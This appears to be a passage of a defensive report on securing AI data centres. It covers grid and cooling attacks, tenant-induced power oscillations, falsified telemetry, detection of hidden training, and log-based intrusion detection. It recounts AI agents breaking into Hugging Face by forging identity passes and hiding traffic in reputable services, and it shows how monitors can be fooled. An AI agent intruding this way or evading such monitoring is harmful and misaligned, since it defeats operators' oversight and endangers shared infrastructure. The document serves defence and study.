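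The BMC findings support starting with basic steps that require no new research: replacing factory passwords, taking BMCs off the internet and installing firmware updates. A standard that enforced these steps would not stop the most capable states, but it would close openings that Lava and runZero found in large numbers.

### Replacing foreign components

The American Security Project reports that US technology companies regularly buy Chinese circuit boards, optical transceivers (which convert signals between electricity and light) and, more recently, liquid cooling equipment. It also warns that power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire suppression controls come from a few vendors whose supply chains are hard to trace. IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and move production to more trusted countries.

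IAPS points out that China could use its position as a supplier to put pressure on its rivals. A company that cannot get replacement cooling parts has a problem even if none of the parts it bought were tampered with. The security argument is more speculative, because it requires that a hostile government could make a supplier alter its products, that the alteration would pass inspection, and that the altered part could reach something important.

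Removing common Chinese components from the market could, however, delay new sites or make them more expensive, because new suppliers would need time to build capacity and prove their quality. American Security Project itself says that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Neither organisation estimates the cost of replacing the components.

A change of country would not remove the weaknesses researchers have documented either. AMI, Supermicro, HPE, Dell and Cisco are all US companies, and an attacker who can use an ordinary flaw in an American BMC doesn't need a cooperative factory in China. In Moore's count of flaws by maker, Dell and the Chinese company H3C tie for first with 12 each, but the count can't rank the makers by quality because it partly reflects which products his team examined most closely.

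A sensible order of replacement would depend on what each part can control. A cooling controller with a network connection can stop equipment, and a component on the BMC's internal connection may be able to reach the server's management system. A bare circuit board or a coolant pipe runs no software, so an attacker would have to add hardware to it. The same reasoning applies to foreign equipment in the power grid, where one altered controller could affect many buildings. Replacing everything from one country at once would direct much of the effort to parts unlikely to give an intruder any control.

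## From servers to power and cooling: experiments, simulations and grid events

A data centre's computers affect its physical equipment in two ways. Control networks carry commands to pumps, chillers and power switches, so an intruder who gets into this operational technology (OT) can stop the cooling or cut the electricity. The computing itself also draws power, so whoever decides when thousands of chips work largely decides how much electricity the site takes from the grid. An intruder might need only an ordinary tenant's account to do this.

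Attackers have stopped a turbine and heated freezers through control networks, but none of the cases below happened in a data centre. The evidence on the computing load comes from grid accidents, small experiments and simulations.

### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that connect each site to its grid operator, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware. The operators lost remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised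 the Polish grid.

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network from March 2025 and copied its database of user accounts in July. In December, attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people carried out the earlier intrusion and the December attack. If they did, they stole passwords and then waited, much as Volt Typhoon did in US utilities.

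Attackers did stop equipment at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that they entered through a wind farm. From there they reached a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to communicate with remote equipment, where they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's control network for a week. On 29 December, they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system, then locked the staff out with new passwords. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers never lost heat or power.

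Staff at the plant did not recognise this as an attack. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska looked further because it knew of the other attacks that day, and its investigation took more than three months. The attackers had wrecked the controller they came through and reset the devices along their route. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had kept its event log through the reset. The main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed this one.

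The smaller plant is a fairly good model for a data centre's cooling system, which also depends on programmable controllers and on contractors who connect from outside. The main difference is that the plant's staff could reload their controllers before any customer noticed, whereas a data centre with racks that each give off 100 kilowatts of heat would probably leave its staff much less time. A data centre that treated an unexplained cooling failure as a contractor's mistake could miss an intruder who was still there.

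### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, a cyberattack caused fridges and freezers in French supermarkets to heat up. It affected 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. The attackers accessed central refrigeration controllers, which contractors use to check temperatures over the internet, and triggered prolonged defrost cycles. One store manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40 degrees Celsius. Paris prosecutors also linked the attack to fires, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

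The Danish manufacturer Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were old models that no longer received security updates. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that the authorities had not identified the attackers or how they got in. It is therefore unknown whether the attackers had had access for months or gained it that weekend.

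In the French case, the attackers sent a legitimate defrost command to hundreds of similar refrigeration controllers at the wrong time. Refrigeration systems defrost every day, so the attackers didn't need to break the system's logic. An intruder could misuse a data centre's chillers or pumps in the same way, and WilmerHale cites the case in its advice to data centre developers. However, a large data centre usually has engineers on site and spare cooling units, and its controllers should not be reachable from the internet. Processors also slow down or switch off when they overheat, so such an attack would be more likely to halt the work than to destroy the chips. The cooling machinery may be less well protected. Cooling Post reports that Iran-sponsored attackers reprogrammed an Israeli food company's refrigeration controllers and destroyed its compressors.

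Two months before the French attack, the security firm Claroty showed that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off cooling while falsifying the temperature readings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* describes the research, and Food & Drink Business reports that the manufacturer has released a fix. The mining group REF3364 used the same kind of deception when it made busy GPUs look idle. A cooling failure should be harder to keep hidden in a data centre, because the servers have their own temperature sensors. If an intruder falsified only the cooling system's readings, thousands of servers would still report that they were too hot.

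### Separate networks and interlocks

The basic defence is to put power and cooling controls on networks that tenants and office computers cannot reach. WilmerHale also recommends separating these controls from each other and keeping remote access off by default. When a vendor needs to connect, the operator should approve the session, limit its length and record it.

The Polish case shows how separation can fail without anyone noticing. The wind farm and the heat plant had no reason to communicate, but they shared a private mobile network that allowed any device on it to contact any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises operators to trust a private mobile network they don't control no more than the internet, and to allow only the connections the equipment needs.

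Complete separation is rarely practical in an AI data centre, because administrators need to switch racks on and off over the servers' management network, as in NVIDIA's blueprint. The operator therefore has to decide which commands may pass between the two sides and block the rest.

A safety interlock stops equipment at a fixed limit, whatever the control software commands. One example is a thermal switch wired into a heater's power supply. It has no network connection, so no server can override it. Such a switch on a defrost heater would have limited the temperature in the French stores even with an attacker in control of the software. In a data centre, hard-wired limits could keep pumps from running dry and maintain a minimum flow of coolant.

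Most interlocks protect equipment by switching something off, which also stops the service. An intruder who wanted an outage could try to trigger them. Interlocks can also cause problems when many act together, as has happened on the grid around Virginia's data centres.

### When data centres leave the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in an area of Virginia with many data centres. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, the line's automatic equipment then tried several times to restore power, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Each fault reduced the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

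About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared, all of it from data centres, though the utility had not disconnected any of it. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel when the grid voltage drops. Many UPSs also count the drops. After three within a minute, they typically switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours.

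A sudden drop in demand is a problem because power stations keep producing electricity that nobody is using. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and the voltage reached 107 percent of normal. Neither was dangerous, but operators had to bring the voltage down.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, says that about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand disconnected after a mechanical failure on one line. The data centres disconnected in two waves. The first raised the voltage, which caused more of them to disconnect. PJM lost nearly 4 percent of its total demand and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

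Neither event involved an attacker, and the computers kept running on backup power. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames near-identical designs that companies copied from one campus to the next. Each building's settings suited that building, but nobody had coordinated them with one another or with the utility's equipment.

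The events show that backup controls acting together can cause a large loss of demand. This matters for security because an intruder who could command the UPSs at many sites might cause a similar loss without any fault on the grid. That would require access to the OT of several companies, which would be much harder than breaking into one site. The grid also withstood the loss both times, but the 2026 event was two and a half times the size of the first, and the number of data centres is still growing.

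Better settings would reduce the danger from both accidents and attacks. US regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, these will not yet include requirements for the voltage and frequency disturbances a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. NERC should add those requirements in 2027.

### Power swings in AI training

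A data centre can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. During training, the GPUs in a cluster alternate in unison between calculating, which takes a great deal of power, and exchanging results, which takes much less. The site's demand therefore rises and falls with every step of the training run. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the problem using production data from large training clusters.

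*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 can cut its power use by 80 percent almost instantly when it stops calculating. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them did this together, demand would fall by about 28 megawatts within milliseconds. Power stations respond much more slowly. NVIDIA says they take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Power swings can do more harm when they repeat. A grid's generators tend to oscillate against one another at certain natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation, an effect called resonance. Choukse and colleagues warn that resonance could physically damage grid equipment. Their warning is about ordinary training, and it is more credible because it comes from companies that have good reason to want more grid connections.

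### Bit2Watt's tests and simulations

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) asked whether a tenant could deliberately cause harmful power variations. Their hypothetical attacker rents GPUs legally and runs programs that make the GPUs' power use rise and fall. This requires no special privileges, stolen password or software flaw. The researchers, at Zhejiang University in China, combined measurements on real equipment with simulations of much larger systems.

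The headline results use two measures. The first is total harmonic distortion (THD). Ideally, the current from the grid follows a smooth wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. A distorted current consists of this wave plus faster ones, called harmonics, and THD compares their sizes:

THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) / I₁

Here I₁ is the size of the main wave and the other terms are the sizes of the harmonics. In the simulation, THD reached 46.8 percent, against a recommended limit of 13 percent. Heating depends on the square of the current, so this THD raises the heating of a simple wire by about 22 percent, which is enough to wear out equipment faster or trip its protection. Ji and colleagues overstate the effect when they interpret the result as nearly half the current doing no useful work.

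The second measure is the damping ratio, written ζ, which describes how quickly an oscillation dies away after a disturbance. Each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times as large as the one before. The swings shrink if the ratio is positive, stay the same size if it is zero, and grow if it is negative. With 200 manipulated GPUs, the simulated system had a ratio of 0.46, so each swing would be about 4 percent as large as the last. With 1,000 GPUs the ratio was −0.27, so each swing would be nearly six times as large as the last until equipment reached its limit or switched off.

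Both headline figures come from the simulation, which differed from the hardware test in several ways:

| | Hardware test | Headline simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the power system | About 8 kilowatts | 1 megawatt |
| GPUs | Six, in three workstations | 1,000 |
| Share of power from solar and similar sources | About 40% | 90% |
| Timing of the GPUs | As achieved on real machines | Perfectly synchronised |
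| Main result | More current throughout, and a distorted current at the UPS | THD of 46.8% and a damping ratio of −0.27 |

In the hardware test, the variation in voltage inside the UPS rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the suggested limit. But the paper does not report that the small system became unstable or that any equipment shut down.

In a separate measurement, the researchers changed the supply voltage to a room of about 100 GPUs by more than 10 percent, and power use changed by only about 1 percent. The power supplies draw more current when the voltage falls, which can pull the voltage down further. This supports one part of the mechanism on real equipment, but the researchers were not running the attack in that room.

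### From six GPUs to a thousand

The simulation has more than 160 times as many GPUs as the test. The total swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs only if their loads all rise and fall together. If their timing is random, most of the swings cancel out, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of GPUs. A thousand GPUs with random timing would produce about as large a swing as 32 GPUs in step.

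A real attacker would be somewhere in between. Ji and colleagues write that perfect alignment is "still a challenge". In one case they modelled, small timing errors reduced the combined swing by about 20 percent. They argue that an attacker could make up for this with more GPUs. But every extra machine costs money, has to be synchronised and gives the provider another chance to notice.

Power supplies are the next obstacle to the attack. In the hardware test, they absorbed most of the fast variation before it reached the rest of the building. The UPS then turned some of what remained into slower distortion, which reached the simulated grid connection. Filtering therefore weakens the attack without removing it. The large simulation included models of power supplies and a UPS, but nobody has checked those models against a real system of that size.

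The simulated load is also doubtful. As printed, its formula has the GPUs' combined demand vary between minus 150 and 250 kilowatts. Negative demand would mean that the GPUs were feeding electricity back into the grid, which they can't do. The formula could be a misprint, but if the simulation used it, the swings were larger than the same GPUs could produce.

The result also depends on which grid is simulated. The headline figure comes from a very small system that gets 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels, which connect through electronics and have no heavy spinning generators to steady them. When those sources supplied only 10 percent of the power, the simulated THD was 19.6 percent, less than half the headline figure but still over the recommended limit.

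The most dramatic result comes from a model of the European transmission network, in which a disturbance affecting 2 percent of demand led to the loss of 81 percent. The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) rightly describes the 81 percent as the product of worst-case assumptions, not a forecast. In July 2026, PJM's grid lost nearly 4 percent of its demand and recovered in minutes. That was a different kind of disturbance, and a grid under more strain might have coped less well, but it shows that a 2 percent disturbance does not have to lead to a collapse.

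*Bit2Watt* therefore gives good evidence that a tenant's programs can distort the current in a small system and stress a UPS, but only weak evidence that 1,000 rented GPUs could destabilise a real data centre's power supply. A test with several hundred GPUs behind a commercial UPS, isolated from the public grid, would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

### Slower swings and the supercomputer test

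In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are also sceptical about fast variations, because they expect a data centre's power electronics to mostly absorb them. They are more concerned about slower swings, like those of ordinary training, because these pass through to the grid.

Researchers tested, with permission, whether coordinated computing on one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers could affect voltage outside the building. They made several of its machines raise and lower their power use together, and measured the voltage in their laboratory about a kilometre away, on the same substation. The voltage rose and fell in time with the computers, but by only 0.2 volts, less than a fifth of a percent of ordinary mains voltage. The team used a small part of the supercomputer, and batteries and flywheels reportedly support its power supply. The test showed a measurable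 effect outside the building, but not a harmful one.

The harmful effects again come from simulation. In a standard power grid model, large, repeated swings pushed the generators' control systems to their limits. The controls could then no longer calm oscillations as they normally do, and the oscillations grew much larger than simpler calculations had predicted. But they remained bounded, and the grid did not collapse.

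Alexakis and colleagues also found that large swings in demand can arise by accident. They modelled three data centres with the same average demand. When a single training job used all the AI capacity, demand swung by 58 percent of its average. With many small, unrelated jobs, the swing was 12 percent. In the third case, which they consider the most realistic for a rental cloud, three large, uncoordinated jobs used 40 percent of the power, and the swing was 29 percent. An operator therefore can't conclude from such a swing that someone is attacking.

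### Smoothing and sensing

Since accidental and deliberate power swings look alike, the same equipment can reduce both. The cheapest methods work on the GPUs. NVIDIA's newer systems can limit how quickly power use rises, keep it above a minimum, and delay the drop when work stops. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a related mode that burns power for a while so that demand falls gradually. These methods waste some electricity.

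Software can also smooth power draw by giving GPUs filler calculations during pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this completely removed the power pulses of training on a very large working cluster. This is the strongest evidence here for any form of smoothing because it comes from normal operation. But users turn the feature on with a single setting, so it can't stop a tenant who wants the power swings, though it is fine for a company's own staff. Firmware limits are better if neither the tenant nor an intruder can change them.

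Energy storage works without the tenant's cooperation. Capacitors or batteries in the rack supply the difference when the GPUs suddenly need more power, and recharge when they need less. The *EasyRider* prototype spread a sudden 80 percent drop in power demand over 30 seconds or more on the grid side. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cautions that capacitor shelves can cover seconds but not minutes, so a site also needs larger batteries. Storage adds components that can fail inside the rack, and the operator has to protect any networked storage controller like other OT.

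Operators also need to measure power quickly enough to see the problem. Ordinary monitoring tools report averages, which hide fast variations. Ji and colleagues found that these tools did little to help detect their attack, while dedicated electrical sensors helped much more. Such sensors can also help find hidden workloads.

Alexakis and colleagues propose tracing a swing in power demand to its source by comparing the site's total demand with the power use of each job. In a simulation with 5,040 groups of machines, the method ranked all 3,455 groups belonging to the three large jobs above the rest. The operator could then delay some jobs slightly so that their swings cancel out, though this would slow the work. The operator would still have to judge whether a swing was deliberate.

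### The US order on foreign grid equipment

Smoothing and network separation do not help if the power equipment itself contains a hidden way in. On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over this risk. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the country's power stations, high-voltage lines and their control systems, but not local distribution.

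The order blocks a purchase, import or installation of equipment only if the Energy Secretary finds both that the equipment, or its software, maintenance or remote access, is connected to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the deal poses an undue risk. Covered Foreign Entities include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and others that the Secretary may add. The Secretary can also require owners to isolate, monitor or replace equipment already in use, but must first consider whether this would endanger the electricity supply.

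The list includes grid-connected inverters, batteries, backup generators, industrial controllers and UPSs that support critical infrastructure. Data centres use all of these. But the definition refers to items used in the grid's own substations, control rooms and power stations, so how much data-centre equipment it covers is unclear. The law firm McGuireWoods says the Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish rules that will clarify which countries, companies and equipment are affected.

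The order says only that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" and gives no example. It would not have stopped the attacks in Poland and France. The attackers in Poland disabled controllers from Siemens, Hitachi and the Polish company Mikronika, often by using factory passwords, and those in France used outdated Danish controllers. The order could still help against a supplier that keeps remote access to thousands of inverters or batteries, because the supplier's government could demand that access in a crisis.

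## Detecting intruders in logs, hosts and networks

Many intruders, like Volt Typhoon, use valid accounts and ordinary administration tools, which leave no malicious file to find. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual review of 661 cases, traces 67 percent of them to stolen or guessed passwords and similar failures. Defenders therefore have to look for actions that make no sense for a given account, machine and time.

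Automatic rules raise an alert when an event breaks an expected pattern. People also hunt for intruders, which means searching the records even when there has been no alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends ranking authorised behaviour by how rare it is. For example, if nearly all of a cluster's servers run the same twelve background programs and ten servers run a thirteenth, an analyst would start with those ten.

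### Sign-ins and control-plane records

Only a few people should administer an AI cluster, and they should always sign in by the same route. HPCwire (2023) describes a design for large computing sites in which administrators sign in to the access zone first and only then to the management zone. Under that design, a management sign-in that doesn't immediately follow an access sign-in is worth investigating, even if the password was correct. HPCwire adds that MIT stopped letting administrators directly use the "root" account, which has unrestricted privileges. They now get those privileges through a tool that records what they do.

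The control plane can also log every request to create a machine, read a stored secret or change a permission. Most of these requests come from software, which behaves more predictably than people do. For example, a data-processing job's account might read the same secret each time the job starts. If that account lists every secret in the cluster, tests what it is allowed to do or connects from a new address, somebody else may be using it.

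An intruder with administrator rights over the control plane can create accounts, give them roles that make later actions look authorised, or switch off the log. According to noze, the agents that broke into Hugging Face found the key that signs the company's identity passes and used it to make their own valid passes. A defender could still catch this by comparing the passes in use with a list of those the identity server issued, provided the intruder can't add to the list.

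### Job submissions

The scheduler records who requested which machines and when. At a company that trains its own models, a few known teams submit large jobs that run for days or weeks, so a small job from an unfamiliar account is easy to spot. Rental clouds have no such pattern because their tenants change and run whatever they like, but the provider can still check whether each machine's workload roughly matches its bookings.

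Kadel, Li and Chen (2026), in *INSIGHT-HPC*, describe a system that makes this comparison at Texas Tech University. For each server and minute, it combines the scheduler's job list with sensor readings from the server's BMC and measurements from the rack's power unit. A jump in power use is suspicious on a server with no job but normal on one that has just started a large job. When a job runs on several servers, the system also looks for a server that behaves differently from the rest.

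The researchers tested it on 79 days of data from a working cluster, with 29 real failures and 140 faults they introduced. It found 82 percent of the faults, and 91 percent of its alerts were correct. But they designed it to find equipment faults, and an intruder, unlike a faulty part, might try to make the machine look healthy.

Kadel and colleagues also found that what is normal can change abruptly. One server's usual air temperature shifted after maintenance, so the system calculates a separate baseline for each period between such changes. If a long-hidden intruder was already active when the operator recorded the baseline, the system treats the intruder's activity as normal.

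An intruder who controls the scheduler can delete a job from its records or submit one in a real user's name. A job missing from the records still uses electricity, so comparing the records with power measurements can help reveal it. A job in a real user's name is harder to find, and the operator may have to ask the user whether they submitted it.

GPU readings can also indicate what kind of work a machine is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish AI training from other work. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time on undisguised workloads. They also disguised training using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. An improved version of the classifier, which had not seen the particular disguise, caught 43 to 87 percent of this training.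 They intended the method for regulators, but a cloud provider could use it to check whether a tenant's work matches what the tenant declared. They warn that anyone with enough control over the software can forge the readings unless the hardware protects them.

### Host behaviour

A server's operating system can report which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. Many AI servers have a narrow task, which makes unusual behaviour easier to see. For example, a server that converts datasets starts the same few programs all day, so it should not open a command shell, download a program or search for cloud passwords.

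Machines that run AI agents are harder to monitor because they routinely run unfamiliar code. Elastic, which sells security software, advises operators not to exempt an agent from monitoring just because they have approved it. Operators can instead silence specific harmless alerts, such as those for repeated software installations, and keep the alerts for password theft and unusual connections.

These host reports are unreliable once an intruder has administrator rights on the server, because the intruder can stop the monitoring program, edit the local logs or install a rootkit. Elastic Security Labs found that VoidLink used separate components to hide network connections from two tools that administrators use to list them, so running another tool on the same server doesn't provide an independent check.

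Mandiant says that network appliances, such as firewalls, and hypervisors, the programs that divide a server into virtual machines, often can't run monitoring software. Spies like these machines for that reason. Defenders depend largely on records of network traffic to detect intruders on them, as they do for most BMCs.

### Management-network traffic and outbound connections

Switches and routers can record which address contacted which other address, when, and how much data passed. Traffic on a management network should be simple, with a few management servers contacting the BMCs and power units, which reply. If one BMC starts contacting others, or an ordinary computing server contacts a power unit, the operator should find out why. This network carries little traffic, so it is much easier to monitor than the fast networks between accelerators.

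According to noze, the outside machine that the Hugging Face agents added to the company's private network reached 181 devices there. A new machine that contacts so many others should attract attention, but an automatic software-deployment system may do the same every day, and the agents had used a key that belonged to such a system. A defender would need to know which machines normally use the key as well as how many devices they contact.

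An intruder who controls only one server can't change what a switch recorded about that server, but an intruder on a management server might be able to, because management servers often configure the switches.

A private training cluster may need outbound connections only to storage, an internal source of software and a few other services. The operator can list those destinations and block the rest. A rental provider can't do this, because its tenants have legitimate reasons to connect almost anywhere.

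Filters that flag websites with bad reputations are little help against intruders who use reputable services. The Hugging Face agents had no control server of their own. They used public services for sharing text and capturing web requests, including more than a hundred single-use addresses. Noze points out that these services have an excellent reputation, so such a filter would not have flagged the traffic. It makes more sense to check whether a particular program has any reason to contact a site. For example, a dataset converter shouldn't contact a text-sharing site, although a developer's browser might.

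Investigators can also use traffic records to show that something did not happen, as Hugging Face did when it ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read.

### The CISA and NCSC guidance

Defenders also have to examine incoming connections. On 23 April 2026, security agencies from ten countries, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published advice on intruders who connect through networks of hacked devices. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) warns that fixed lists of malicious addresses are losing their value because several groups may share one network, a network may contain hundreds of thousands of devices, and those devices change constantly.

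The advice depends on an organisation's size and risk:

| Organisation | Main advice on detecting and blocking relay networks |
|---|---|
| All | Record which devices face the internet and what normally connects to them. Use regularly updated threat lists and require a further proof of identity besides a password |
| Larger or more at risk | Allow only approved addresses to connect remotely. Check each connecting machine's certificate, operating system and time zone |
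| Largest or most at risk | Search for connections from addresses that host home routers or smart devices. Track the relay networks themselves and use traffic records to find new relays |

A large AI cloud would belong in the bottom row. Jamison (2026) notes in *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* that the agencies also want organisations to collect and store logs.

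The October findings on Silent Train, Volt Typhoon's relay system, indicate which of these measures are likely to work best. Help Net Security says that using hacked American devices as the last relay helped the group's connections get past filters based on location or reputation. The group later used business equipment as the last relay, so a search for home routers would miss some of its connections.

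Machine certificates and lists of approved addresses should hold up better, because a random hacked router has no certificate and is not on the list. They would not stop an intruder who arrives through an approved contractor, which is a serious gap because Volt Typhoon targeted many IT contractors. NCSC says its advice will not remove all risk.

### Copying records out of the intruder's reach

Sophos (2023) found that logs were missing in nearly 42 percent of the cases it studied from January 2022 to mid-2023. In 82 percent of the cases with missing logs, the attackers had disabled or wiped them.

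Servers have to copy their log entries to another system promptly because the most useful entries are often those from just before the takeover. An intruder may have hours to delete the evidence of how they got in if a server sends its logs once a day, but if it sends each entry within seconds, most of that evidence is copied before they can delete it. The receiving system needs its own administrators and passwords, and it should not let the sending server change or delete anything. Otherwise, an intruder with one stolen password could change or delete both sets of records.

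An intruder who takes over a machine can still send false log entries or stop sending entries altogether. Mandiant recommends an alert for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs. Kadel and colleagues' system similarly measures how long each important sensor has been silent.

Logs can also be missing when no intruder has deleted them. In its 2026 report, Sophos says that cases with logs missing because organizations hadn't kept them long enough had doubled in a year. Many firewalls kept logs for only seven days, and some for only 24 hours.

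Keeping logs for a long time matters most for detecting intruders who are hardest to notice. Logs kept for only 90 days would usually not go back far enough to show how spies installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Mandiant found had been hidden on network appliances for long periods. In some Volt Typhoon intrusions, a year of logs would have covered only a fifth of the time the intruders had access.

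Storing every log and reading would be expensive. A cluster of 20,000 servers with eight GPUs each would produce about 124 billion readings a day if it recorded Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings for each GPU every second. Records of sign-ins, permission changes and job submissions take up far less space and are more likely to show how an intruder got in, so it makes sense to keep them longest. NIST's (2026) security guidance for high-performance computing, including AI training, adapts 60 standard controls with performance in mind.

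### Comparing records and counting false alarms

An intruder can falsify one record fairly easily, but to stay hidden they must also make other records of the same event agree with it. A hidden job may leave traces in the scheduler, the GPU readings, a switch's traffic records and a power meter. Each additional system the intruder has to alter increases the chance that they make a mistake or trigger an alert.

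*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which a program imitating a cryptocurrency miner ran on an NVIDIA GPU. The reported use of the GPU's computing units stayed at 0 percent, but the chip drew 87 watts, twice its idle level. Either reading alone might have looked harmless. However, both came through the same NVIDIA software, and the mining group REF3364 falsified both kinds of reading on its victims' servers. A power meter outside the server would give a better reading to compare with reported use.

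Independent records also help with false alarms. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea how low the rate must be.

Suppose that an operator has 20,000 machines, of which four are compromised. A check catches 95 percent of compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of healthy ones. On average, it produces:

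True alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

False alarms: 19,996 × 0.001 ≈ 20

Only about 16 percent of the check's alarms are real, even though it sounds excellent. If the operator runs it daily, staff must investigate about 7,300 false alarms a year.

Suppose the operator adds a second, equally accurate check that uses independent data, and investigates only machines that both checks flag. True alarms fall slightly, to 3.8 × 0.95 ≈ 3.6. False alarms fall to 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, or about seven a year if the checks run daily, so nearly every alarm is real.

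This works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If both read the same data in the same way, they flag the same machines, and the added check removes no false alarms. If the intruder has also made the data from the four compromised machines look healthy, both checks will almost certainly miss them:

| Checks | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 3.8 | 20 |
| Two checks of independent data | 3.6 | 0.02 |
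| Two checks of the same accurate data | 3.8 | 20 |
| Two checks of the same falsified data | Almost 0 | 20 |

Most pairs of checks are only partly independent. For example, a software update might change a server's power use and network traffic at the same time, so checks on both would flag it.

The rates in this example are also optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the workloads that were not training. If an operator used it to look for hidden training on 20,000 machines that were supposed to be doing other work, it would raise about 600 false alarms each time it checked them all. Adjusting the classifier to reduce false alarms would probably make it miss more hidden training.

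### Elastic's rules for the Hugging Face intrusion

Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules in its own products. The rules look for four main signs:

- A program that handles data or web requests opens a command shell or downloads something.
- A program collects passwords or keys.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to list the secrets in a cluster.
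- A new program, or one linked to an AI agent, contacts an unusual destination.

These signs would be useful against many intruders, because they depend on behaviour rather than on a particular piece of malware. The mapping is good evidence that the intrusion involved recognisable behaviour, but weaker evidence that Elastic's customers would have stopped it, because Elastic chose the rules after the details were public and has a commercial interest in the result. Elastic also demonstrated the intrusion, but with mock data. It does not claim that the rules cover everything the agents tried, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

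More alerts might not have been enough, since the signals Hugging Face already had did not page its on-call team. Elastic offers a language model that groups related alerts from the same machine. Grouping alerts applies the same logic as the base-rate example, since two unrelated oddities on one healthy server should be much rarer than one.

Elastic also lists behaviour that may distinguish an AI agent from a person. The Hugging Face agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled attacks with pointless or malformed commands. Elastic recommends using such signs only as supporting evidence. Relying on them alone might miss a better agent or flag a clumsy administrator.

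### What dwell-time figures leave out

The latest dwell-time figures vary widely:

| Cases | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| Sophos, customers it already monitored | Median of 2 days |
| Sophos, all cases | Median of 3 days |
| Sophos, organisations that called for help after an incident | Median of 5 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | Median of 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | Median of 122 days |
| Mandiant, North Korean IT workers | Median of 122 days |
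| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | Average of 393 days |

The Sophos figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, and the Mandiant figures cover 2025. Much of the difference between the two sets of figures probably comes from the companies' different customers. In the Sophos sample, 84 percent of cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and manufacturing was the most common industry. Neither sample is a good guide to a large AI cloud, which is more likely to attract spies.

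All the figures share a larger bias, because they include only detected intruders. Suppose a company finds three cryptocurrency miners after three days each, while four spies stay hidden. Its median dwell time is three days. If a better search then finds the spies after 400 days, the median jumps to 400 days, even though the company's security has improved. A rising median can therefore mean that intruders are hiding for longer or that defenders are finding more of the intruders who were already hidden.

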